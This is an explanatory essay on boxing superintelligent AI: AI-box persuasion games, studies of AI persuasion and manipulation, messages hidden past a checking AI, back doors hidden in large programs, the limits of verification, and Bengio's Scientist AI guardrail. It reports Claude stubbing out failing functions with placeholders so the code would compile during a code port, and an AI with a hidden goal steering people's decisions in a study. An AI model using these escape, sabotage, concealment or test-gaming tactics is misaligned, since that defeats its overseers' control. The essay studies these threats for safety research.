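The agent must give later episodes no weight at all, because even a small weight on each can add up to more than the current reward. Suppose each episode has a single reward of at most 1, and the agent usually earns 0.8. A flaw in training makes it also value rewards in the next 10,000 episodes, each at 1% of the weight of the current one. If taking control of the laboratory would raise all those later rewards from 0.8 to 1, the plan is worth 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 20 to the agent. That is twenty times the most it could earn in the current episode, so it would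 give up its whole current reward for a modest chance of success. BoMAI avoids this because its planning formula leaves out later episodes. As with the episodic oracles, nobody knows how to guarantee that a trained neural network would do the same.

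## A supervisor who reads and copies free text

In the simplest version of boxing, the AI answers in ordinary prose, and one supervisor reads the answer and decides what to copy out. The supervisor is the only filter, because no program checks the text and nothing in the design removes the AI's reasons for misusing it. They must refuse to release the AI however well it argues, and must also recognise harmful text and avoid copying it out.

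### The AI-box games

In 2002, Yudkowsky began testing whether people could manage the first of these tasks. He played a superintelligence in a box, and someone else played the gatekeeper, the only person who could release it. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper didn't release it, Yudkowsky paid them a small sum.

He wrote detailed rules after the first two games. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Gatekeepers can resist however they like, even by refusing to be convinced, but they must keep talking until the time is up. The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out, so if a gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say the AI has produced one. The players keep the conversation secret and announce only the outcome, unless both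 agree to say more.

The gatekeepers in the first two games stood to gain $10 and $20, and both released Yudkowsky. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported three later games against people who had offered thousands of dollars as stakes. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped playing. Tuxedage, a LessWrong user who took up the game about a decade later, reported three wins and three losses as the AI. In two of the losses, the gatekeepers had paid $300 to play and would have owed another $750 if they had released the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game, not registered beforehand, in which the writer released an AI player who shared their home.

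*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) cites the early games as a replicated result, and concludes from this that developers shouldn't let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence. That may well be a wise precaution, but the games are weak support for it, and Yudkowsky himself called them "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Without transcripts, nobody else can tell why a gatekeeper gave in. They may have met an argument that would also have worked on a real supervisor, or they may not have taken a ten-dollar game seriously. A third party read the log of one of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, but the gatekeeper won that game.

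The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine a superintelligence persuading them, and Tuxedage picked the highest bidders. Neither group is a good guide to how professional guards would behave. Nobody knows how many games went unreported, so the published results don't give a success rate.

Yudkowsky's record is weak evidence that higher stakes protect the gatekeeper. He won three of his five games, including both of the low-stakes ones. If the stakes made no difference and he was going to win three games anyway, both low-stakes games would be among the wins three times in ten. The later gatekeepers also differed from the earlier ones in their motives. Yudkowsky thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that nothing could persuade them.

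The wins suggest that a person's confidence in their own resistance is weak evidence that they would resist. Even two winning gatekeepers came to doubt their earlier confidence. One, who beat Tuxedage, had put the AI's chances at 2% beforehand but later believed that he would have lost under the usual rules. The other had put them at less than 1%, but afterwards saw a large chance that he would have given in if he hadn't read Tuxedage's accounts of earlier games.

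The game's rules make the gatekeeper's job harder than a real supervisor's in one way, because a real supervisor could read one message and walk away, and easier in another, because the gatekeeper's opponent is only human. They also leave out the supervisor's second task. A gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a nanotechnological factory hasn't lost the game, even though a real AI could use the factory to escape.

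### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on persuasion. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

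| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in attitude, in points above the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | The tournament, which had 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
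| 43 of the same debaters | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models | A prompt telling them to persuade with information | About 13 to 14 |

The AI beat every group, by margins ranging from 4.1 points over the coached debaters to 8.2 points over the random workers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

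Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

The most worrying result for a supervisor is that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

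Unlike the games, these experiments had random assignment, large samples and public data. They show that AI models well short of superintelligence can already out-persuade skilled humans in text. But the participants weren't guarding anything, had no training or instructions to resist, and had nothing to lose by agreeing. An average shift of 13 points moves someone from 45 to 58 on a question of public policy, which is far short of getting a supervisor to break a standing order.

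The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later. That matters for elections but offers little reassurance here, because a supervisor needs to stay persuaded only long enough to copy a file.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warnings help people resist a manipulative AI. In the study, 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire, with help from an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. When it did, people made the choice it wanted 65.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% when a second, weaker AI watched the conversation and privately warned them of manipulation. The warnings also made people less likely to take good advice from an honest assistant, by 8.6 percentage points. A 30.4% failure rate is alarming for a safeguard, though it may be an overstatement because some participants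 might have made the bad choice without any manipulation.

Professional experience doesn't guarantee resistance either. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 post on AI boxing, describes the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested the company's chatbot LaMDA. He came to see it as "a sweet kid", shared confidential information about it, invited a lawyer to represent it, and lost his job. LaMDA presumably wasn't trying to cause any of this. However, Lemoine was only one tester, and colleagues who talked to it without incident would not have made the news.

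None of this evidence shows that a trained and forewarned supervisor would fail against a superintelligence, but it also gives no good reason to expect the supervisor to succeed.

### Text that a person could have written

One response is to stop the AI from writing anything a human couldn't have written. *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* describes a pair of AIs. The first looks for an answer that the judges will probably accept, and tries to make it look like human work. The second, which has more computing power, estimates how likely it is that a person wrote the answer. It takes the answer's correctness as given, so solving a hard problem doesn't count against the first AI. If a superhuman form of persuasion exists, the second AI should judge that a text using it is unlikely to be human work.

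This would cap persuasion at the human level, a real gain against a superintelligence. But human-level persuasion can still succeed, as Yudkowsky, Tuxedage and confidence tricksters have shown. The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that limiting length and speed might achieve part of the same effect more easily, at least for the models of 2026, though a superintelligence might do far more with 54 words.

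The cap also applies to useful content. The post compares the second AI to a person judging whether a chimpanzee made a certain tool. The person would accept a sharpened stick but reject a steel spear, however good it was. One commenter argued that the method won't solve a problem people have no real chance of solving, and that if they do have a chance, developers could just train an AI on the successful human attempts.

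The AI could instead imitate a person who has had plenty of time. It might produce in a day a paper that would take a good researcher a year to write, and a laboratory could ask for hundreds of such papers. They would be very valuable, for much the same reason as the counterfactual oracle's predictions of next year's research, but they would only provide human ideas sooner.

Hidden messages are harder to exclude. If the AI has read Bob's public encryption key on the internet, it could encrypt a message to him and hide it in apparently random details of an image. The second AI could not read the message without breaking the encryption. The post's author thought this very unlikely, because Bob would have to look for the message, and suggested keeping the output within a small group. Plain prose also has less room than an image for random-looking data. But the second AI has to consider every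 way of hiding a message, because any one of them would be enough.

### Whether to open another channel

A supervisor can also decide case by case how much to read. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* recommends opening a channel between researchers and a boxed AI only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. In symbols, they should open it if

B > Δp × L,

where B is the value of what they expect to learn, Δp is the increase in the probability that the AI gets out, and L is the loss if it does.

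Suppose a team receives only a percentage score from an automated test of the AI, and wonders whether to read a page of the AI's own explanation too. The page would save them $2 million of work. (All the figures here are invented.)

| Added chance of escape (Δp) | Loss (L) | Expected cost | Read the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 million | No |
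| 1 in 10,000 | $100 trillion | $10 billion | No |

The post also recommends starting with the channels that give the most benefit per bit. A percentage takes about seven bits, so if it is worth $700,000 to the team, they gain about $100,000 per bit. A page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 bits in ordinary storage, so its $2 million value comes to about $83 per bit. The post concedes that bits are a crude measure of risk, partly because people judge better when they have time to think. A supervisor who spends a week on one page can judge it better than one who reads fifty pages in an afternoon.

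Another recommendation is that a team working with a sufficiently capable AI should usually remove a researcher rather than add one, because each reader is another person the AI could manipulate. Whether this is right depends on how many readers must approve a release. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of winning over any given reader. If either of two readers can release text alone, the risk rises to almost 2%. If both must agree, and their judgements are independent, it falls to 0.01%. Their judgements probably wouldn't be independent, though, because they would be reading the same text.

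Estimating Δp is harder. If an escape would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year, the $2 million page is worth reading only if it adds less than a 1 in 50 million chance of escape, and no practical experiment could establish a probability that small.

The post proposes a contest as a rough test of a box. A team of persuasion experts would play the boxed AI, and another player would act as the researcher. The researcher would earn points for each scientific question the AI answered correctly and lose a great many if it escaped. This would be a clear improvement on the AI-box games, because it would score usefulness and safety together and could rank different boxes. But the persuaders would be human, so a box that did well might still fail against a superintelligence.

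### Answers that the supervisor cannot judge

Even a supervisor immune to persuasion would still have to tell harmful answers from good ones. Suppose one answer in ten is harmful, and the supervisor rejects half of the harmful answers and 5% of the good ones. The harmful share of the answers they copy falls from 10% to about 5.5%. If they can't tell the difference and reject 5% of each, the share stays at 10%. A hostile superintelligence would also choose the harmful answers that look best, so a supervisor's success at catching ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to how many of these answers they would catch.

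*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this as the main objection to boxing, ahead of manipulation. It describes an AI that may talk only to one person, Alice. To build technology that no human could have invented, she will almost certainly have to do things she doesn't understand, and the AI then acts through her. The argument is strongest for instructions that look correct but do harm when people follow them, but it also applies to plain advice.

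For example, a supervisor might ask whether an old chemical plant can safely reopen. The AI knows that one type of valve there cracks in a hard frost, but it writes three pages of true sentences about the pipework and leaves out the valve. The supervisor could check each sentence, find no mistakes and copy out the whole report.

Honesty would prevent this if the AI told the supervisor what it believes, including relevant facts they didn't know to ask about. Obedience would also be enough, because the supervisor wants to find out whether the plant is safe. Neither requires friendliness, and an honest AI might not care about the people living near the plant. A limited goal like BoMAI's would remove the AI's reason to seek release, but if that goal is the supervisor's approval, a reassuring report might earn more approval than a warning about valves.

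A supervisor who can't count on the superintelligence to be honest or obedient can safely rely only on conclusions they can check themselves. That could still save a lot of work, since checking an answer is often quicker than finding it, but it rules out most of the questions on which they would want its opinion.

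## Designs and programs that people carry out

The most valuable outputs of a boxed superintelligence would probably be designs that people build, such as a drug or a machine, or large programs that they run. These outputs can do harm even if the AI never persuades anyone of anything false, because people only have to follow its instructions.

### Alice as the AI's arms and legs

In *If Anyone Builds It*, the argument about Alice, the only person the AI may talk to, has four premises and a conclusion:

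1. People build superintelligent AI for intellectual feats that no human could achieve.
2. To build what it invents, Alice must take many steps that she doesn't fully understand.
3. Nobody can verify that the invention does what the AI claims and nothing else.
4. The AI has a strong incentive to trick her.
5. Therefore the AI can use Alice as its arms and legs, and the box no longer protects anyone.

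Taking steps without understanding them isn't dangerous in itself. A nurse can safely give a vaccine without knowing how it works, because other people have tested it. People can also rely on a proof checker's verdict without seeing the proof. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that nobody can verify everything the invention does. If engineers could, Alice could follow the instructions blindly and the AI still couldn't use her to do harm.

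Yudkowsky and Soares argue that checking a superintelligence's invention would be like trying to understand a machine from an advanced alien race that has every reason to trick us. The comparison seems fair for a machine whose construction is completely unfamiliar. But people can choose which kinds of invention to accept, and some are much easier to check than others.

### What tests can miss

Almost the whole specification of a file compression program is that unpacking a compressed file must give back the original. People can check this every time by unpacking the file and comparing the result with the original before they delete anything. The program might also send copies of the files to a stranger, so they should isolate it too, by running it on a computer with no network connection. With both precautions, it can do little worse than waste time and disk space.

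People can't write a complete specification for a drug. They can write down what it should do, such as lower blood pressure, but they can't list everything it mustn't do to a human body. They also can't isolate the drug and still benefit from it.

| Output | What people can check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| File compressor | Whether each file comes back unchanged | Very little, if the program can't reach anything else |
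| Battery | Its capacity, and what happens when they heat or crush it | A fault under conditions that nobody tried |
| Blood-pressure drug | Its effects on the people in a trial | Harm that is rare or takes years to appear |
| Cleaning product | Its effects on skin, lungs and surfaces | A reaction with some other product |

Ordinary products have done harm in all these ways. Builders used asbestos because it resists fire, but it can cause cancer decades after somebody breathes it in. Bleach and ammonia are both good cleaners, but mixing them releases a poisonous gas.

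A trial can also miss harm that appears quickly but is rare. Suppose a drug kills 1 in 10,000 people who take it. In a trial of 3,000 people, the chance that it kills nobody is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If doctors then give it to 100 million people, it will kill about 10,000 of them. Researchers would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing at least one death, and they might dismiss a single death as a coincidence.

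This calculation assumes that any harm is accidental. A hostile superintelligence could find out how long trials usually last and try to design a drug that becomes harmful a year after a typical trial would end. Enrolling ten times as many people for the same length of time would not reveal the problem. Such a drug may be chemically impossible, but people outside the box might have no way of knowing that.

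### A million lines of code in eleven days

Another, more mundane problem with large programs is that they take a long time to read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an early version of the company's model Claude Fable 5, with up to about 64 copies working at once, to translate 535,496 lines of Zig in eleven days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

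Assuming a careful reader gets through 200 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines would take about 2,700 hours, or 67 forty-hour weeks. The finished change added just over a million lines, which would take about 5,000 hours. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, which would take a person six and a half hours to read.

Claude ran commands on a cloud server and pushed its changes to the project's shared code while doing this work, so it was not isolated. Early on, some copies of Claude ran commands that interfered with files other copies were working on, and Sumner had to tell all the copies to stop using those commands.

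Sumner read a lot of the new code but relied mainly on other checks. Bun already had a large test suite that worked whatever language Bun was written in. On one operating system, it made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only when it passed every test on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change for errors, without seeing the author's reasoning. After the merge, the team tested the parts of Bun that read code and data files by running them 100 billion times on automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. They also released a trial version before the official one.

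The port introduced 19 known regressions (faults in things that used to work), and Sumner reports that the team has fixed them all. In one case, the original code did necessary work inside a check. The Rust equivalent disappears from release builds, so the feature worked in the developers' test builds but broke in the version for users. Another mistake lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which affected only large projects. These were accidents, but a hostile author could deliberately write code that fails only after release or only at a large scale.

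A port is also unusually easy to check because the old program defines nearly everything the new one should do, whereas an invention has no old version to compare it with. Bun's tests were meant to catch accidental errors, not deliberate sabotage. Suppose an AI hid a back door that opened only when the program received a specific 16-byte password. There are 2¹²⁸ possible passwords, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so 100 billion random attempts would have less than one chance in 10²⁷ of finding the right one. A person reading the code might notice the comparison with the password, but a superintelligence would presumably disguise it as something ordinary.

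The AI reviewers would have offered little protection against such a plan, because they were copies of Claude, the author. If Claude had wanted to plant a back door, its reviewers would probably have wanted to let it through. Nothing in Sumner's account suggests that Claude wanted to plant one.

Paying people to read the code is an easier problem than making sure they would recognise a back door. At an assumed $100 an hour, one complete reading of 535,496 lines would cost about $270,000, while the computing for the port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. A laboratory with a superintelligence could easily afford several readers.

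### What happens to review when code is cheap

Developers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

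The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, it was handling about three times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only one and a half times as many human reviewers. AI tools took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
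| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out other problems because they did not measure defects, outages or how hard the code would be to maintain.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review. When humans did get involved, they often steered the AI instead of examining its code independently.

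People sometimes give AI-written code extra attention. The same survey cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, though AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

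These developers had deadlines and little reason to suspect sabotage, so their habits don't show how well a determined team could check a superintelligence's code. Their habits are better evidence of what happens to safeguards that depend on people's time as an AI's output grows. A company that made money from a boxed AI's programs would face the same pressure to approve them quickly.

### Why no procedure can test every program

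Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that however much reviewers improve, a perfect one is mathematically impossible. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can solve it for every program and input.

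Suppose that somebody had a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always correctly determined whether running a program R on data D would harm people. They could take any program T and input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm that does two things:

1. It runs T on I in isolation, which harms nobody.
2. If T stops, it does something that harms people.

HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops, so using the Harm procedure on HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops, whatever T is. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such procedure can exist.

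*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this more directly with an AI that contains a copy of the program meant to verify it. The AI runs this verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned", so the verifier is wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute whether the superintelligence is safe. But their proof applies only to a procedure that must give the right answer every time. A verifier can also answer "don't know", and people can reject everything that gets this answer.

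For example, they might accept only programs in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions and no part can restart itself. A simple check can confirm this, and all such programs eventually stop. The check would also reject many programs that do stop, but rejecting them by mistake does no harm. Christiano made the same point about the verifier for his encrypted box.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published a similar reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Engineers are likewise interested in particular programs, which they can write in ways that make them easier to verify, as they have already done for an operating system.

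Very small programs show how hard this can be and why it isn't hopeless. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of their journal paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues noted that about 40 idealised computers with only five working states seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a proof that a computer could check, without needing a procedure that worked for every program.

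Alfonseca and colleagues rejected the idea of limiting AI to programs that people can verify. They thought an AI that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would have to take in the state of the whole world and be able to run any program. This may explain why nobody could verify the superintelligence itself. But people who keep it isolated only have to verify its output, such as a design for a water pump, which can be much simpler than the AI.

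Melo and colleagues suggest building systems entirely from parts that people have proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. They also describe a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. Both methods require a precise definition of what is unacceptable. Such a definition is much easier to write for a file compressor than for a drug, for reasons unrelated to the halting problem.

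For everything else, people have to rely on imperfect checks. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such checks could have an arbitrarily small error rate, and they noted in the 2016 version of their paper that people already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe. An error rate of one in a million would be excellent if faults were accidental, but it is less reassuring when a superintelligence may be looking for the one design in a million that passes by mistake.

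### What better checking would cost

People can reduce this risk by changing what they ask for and how they put it into use. Suppose a city wants a better way to purify its drinking water, and a boxed superintelligence offers two designs. One uses a completely new membrane that removes 99.9% of the pollution, and the other is a clever arrangement of sand and charcoal that removes 98%.

The city should probably choose the sand and charcoal, even though they leave twenty times as much pollution in the water. Its engineers know how these materials behave over decades, so the AI has far fewer ways to hide something harmful. During the Bun port, Sumner similarly favored simplicity, telling the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Such a rule also makes it harder for the AI to persuade people to accept something they don't understand.

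The city could then hire independent experts. Five chemists working for six months at $100 an hour would cost about $520,000. If each independently had a 40% chance of spotting a hidden flaw, all five would miss it only about 8% of the time. But a superintelligence would look for a flaw that nobody with a chemist's training would spot, and hiring more chemists would then help very little.

A second AI could help the chemists by pointing out possible problems. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says it is much easier to judge whether a suspected bug is real than to find it. The second AI could therefore save the chemists a lot of time, provided its goals lead it to report the flaws it finds. If it stays silent, they have no suspected problems to judge and may take its silence as reassurance.

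Staged trials would limit the damage from anything the experts missed. The city could install the filter in one building for a year, then in one district for two years, and then everywhere. A poison that acted within a few months would harm perhaps 200 people instead of two million. The trials would delay the benefits by three years and would not reveal a poison that took ten years to act.

Trials work because people can learn from a failure and try again. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try, though he doesn't claim that any of the difficulties he lists would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and unlimited retries. People can easily try again after a faulty filter in one building, but they might not be able to after a self-replicating machine fails. Staged trials therefore offer the least protection when a failure would be most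 dangerous.

Finally, the city could compare answers from separately built AIs. It should ask them all the same narrow question about one design, such as which substances the filter will release in its tenth year, because honest AIs asked for a filter might propose different designs. Suppose that each of two AIs has a 1% chance of missing a harmful substance. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 1 time in 10,000. If half of each AI's mistakes come from a shared flaw, such as the same error in their training data, both will miss it about 1 time in 200. Two misaligned AIs might also both choose not to report the substance. The city would also have to pay for a second superintelligence and a second box.

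Even with these drawbacks, a boxed superintelligence could be extremely useful by any ordinary commercial standard. Human engineers can understand the sand and charcoal arrangement once they see it, but they might have taken decades to think of it.

It is harder to reject if the output must be powerful enough for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky believes that no output people can check is powerful enough to save the world. Nobody has proved this, and alignment research is the most obvious possible exception, because other researchers could check it before anyone used it. People disagree about whether they could do so reliably. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces much of its author's disagreement with Christiano to this issue, guessing that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify.

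The other difficulty is that trials take time. Three years of trials would be acceptable if the goal were clean water, but a pivotal act has to happen before a competitor builds something catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that if one company kept its AI tightly constrained, a more reckless developer's AI would end up controlling the future.

### Goals when the checks are incomplete

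An AI's goals matter very little when people can check everything important about its output, as long as the AI has some reason to produce good work. The file compressor is close to this case.

People can check only part of what a new machine or drug designed by the AI does, and they have to rely on the AI for the rest. A friendly AI would not design a water filter that slowly poisoned a city, and neither would an obedient one whose supervisor wanted clean water.

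A limited goal gives weaker protection. An AI whose only goal is for its filter to pass this year's inspection has nothing to gain from adding a poison that acts in ten years. Ordinary trials would then be much more informative, because people would be looking for mistakes instead of sabotage. But the AI would have no reason to prevent harm that the inspection didn't measure, and it might take any shortcut that let the filter pass.

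Claude took such a shortcut during the Bun port. When Sumner told it to make all the code compile, it replaced functions that had errors with placeholders that compiled but did none of the work. Anyone who tried to use one of those functions would soon discover that it was missing, but a shortcut in a water filter might go unnoticed for years.

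## A predictor trained to have no goals

The designs described so far start with an AI that has goals, then either contain it or arrange its rewards so that escaping gains it nothing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training an AI that never acquires goals, called Scientist AI. It produces theories to explain data and estimates how likely statements are to be true, but takes no actions. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a pioneer of deep learning, and Michael Cohen had earlier helped design BoMAI.

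In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into a formal safety argument. They note that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence. They instead want to train the AI inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop any preferences.

For each question, the predictor outputs either a probability with a fixed number of binary digits or a notice that no prediction is available. It can also show the intermediate statements it relied on. For example, people could ask whether the new water-filter membrane will release anything poisonous in its tenth year. No affordable trial could answer that in time, so an honest answer would be extremely valuable.

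Bengio and colleagues suggested three uses for the predictor in 2025. Scientists could use it to develop and test hypotheses. Developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm from an action another AI proposes and blocks the action if the risk is too high. A guardrail alone would not stop a competitor who did not install one. Researchers could also use the predictor to help build a superintelligence more safely, which comes closest to a pivotal act.

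### "The manufacturer said it was safe"

Bengio and colleagues think unwanted goals come from two parts of ordinary training. Language models learn to continue text written by people, so they may learn to imitate people's drives to survive, win arguments and get their way. Developers then reward answers that human raters like, which teaches the models to influence people.

Scientist AI's training data therefore separates facts from things people said. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time. For example, the data would record only that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards. The predictor must then estimate whether the claim is true, as part of explaining why somebody made it.

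Suppose that 10% of new solvents are toxic, and that manufacturers call safe solvents safe 95% of the time and toxic ones safe 90% of the time. If a manufacturer calls its solvent safe, the predictor should lower the probability that it is toxic only from 10% to about 9.5%. An independent laboratory would also call safe solvents safe 95% of the time, but toxic ones only 5% of the time, so the same statement from the laboratory should lower the probability to about 0.6%. A model trained only to imitate text would mainly learn that people usually call solvents safe.

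These revised probabilities are an example of a Bayesian posterior, which combines a prior with the evidence. In symbols, the predictor should learn

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is the training data, and y is the statement whose probability people want to know, given x. Computing this exactly is impossible in practice, so the predictor, Q, approximates it. Its training error is zero only if it gives the posterior probability for every question.

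Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because the evidence determines its answers, regardless of what those answers would achieve. An honest predictor can still be wrong. In 1900, it might have called asbestos safe because nobody had collected the relevant evidence.

Separating claims from facts seems a sensible way to discourage imitation, but nobody has shown that it works at scale. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting process must do but don't provide a finished algorithm. Outside science, most of the data would be claims, so the predictor would rarely see a confirmed fact about, say, a politician's motives. The researchers assume the predictor would still learn what "this is true" means, because one fact can explain many different reports. They also want to train it from scratch rather than start with an existing language model, which would make the method harder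 for companies to adopt.

### No reward for what an answer causes

During training, the predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Developers may penalise it for departing from the posterior, but they must not reward it because its answers had good effects, or even because its forecasts came true after people read them. They also must not use such results to choose between saved versions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training.

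The predictor can still learn *about* consequences. People can ask what would happen if they published a certain forecast, and training can reward an answer that matches the posterior. If they later publish the forecast, they may add the observed result to the data for a future predictor, but they may not use it to reward the current one.

To show what this rules out, Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true, so if the predictor forecasts a 70% chance of moving up, the chance becomes 70%. A predictor with the goal of keeping the number near 5 could forecast "probably up" when it was below 5 and "probably down" when it was above. All its forecasts would be accurate, so nobody could detect the steering by checking them.

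Up and down are mirror images here, so a predictor that satisfies the formal symmetry condition must treat them alike. If it pulls the number towards 5 from the positive side, it must pull equally towards −5 from the negative side, which means it can't steer towards 5 from every starting point. But it could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the protection depends on how symmetric the real situation is. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, because an imperfect predictor will break it through ordinary errors. They acknowledge that even the training process's symmetry is hard to test from the outside.

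### Checking an answer before releasing it

Ordinary software, which people can inspect, decides whether to release each answer. People first specify a harmful event, H. The software asks the predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and how likely H is if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if

log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where α is a limit that people choose.

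Suppose H is a large chemical attack this year. People want to block any answer that would raise the odds of H by half or more, so they set α to about 0.41. The predictor estimates that the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 if the software withholds a certain answer and 3 in 10,000 if the software releases it. Releasing the answer would roughly triple the odds, an increase of 1.10 in log-odds. This is more than α, so the software withholds the answer.

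A hundred answers that each raised the odds by 5% would all pass this check, but together they would multiply the odds by about 130. Bengio and colleagues must therefore separately assume that answering a whole series of questions with the ideal posterior and this check would keep the total risk within an acceptable limit.

Some forecasts are self-confirming, meaning they would come true once people read them. If there is more than one such forecast, the software can also choose the least harmful, using rules that people have written. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also suggested making predictions for an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect, much as a counterfactual oracle does.

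A serious weakness is that the harm estimates come from the predictor itself. If it has a hidden goal and underestimates the danger of its own answers, the software will release them.

### How rare dangerous predictors would have to be

Training starts with random settings and involves further chance, so it could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call one dangerous if using it, even with the check in place, would raise the odds of H too far above what they would be if it never answered. They prove that

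chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the possible predictors at the start of training are grouped by their training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

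The proof follows almost directly from these definitions. It assumes that C is finite and that training cannot reach predictors that were impossible at the start. The result is reassuring only if C × R is small, which the theorem does not establish.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated mistakes, or very large ones. They give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 users severely, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

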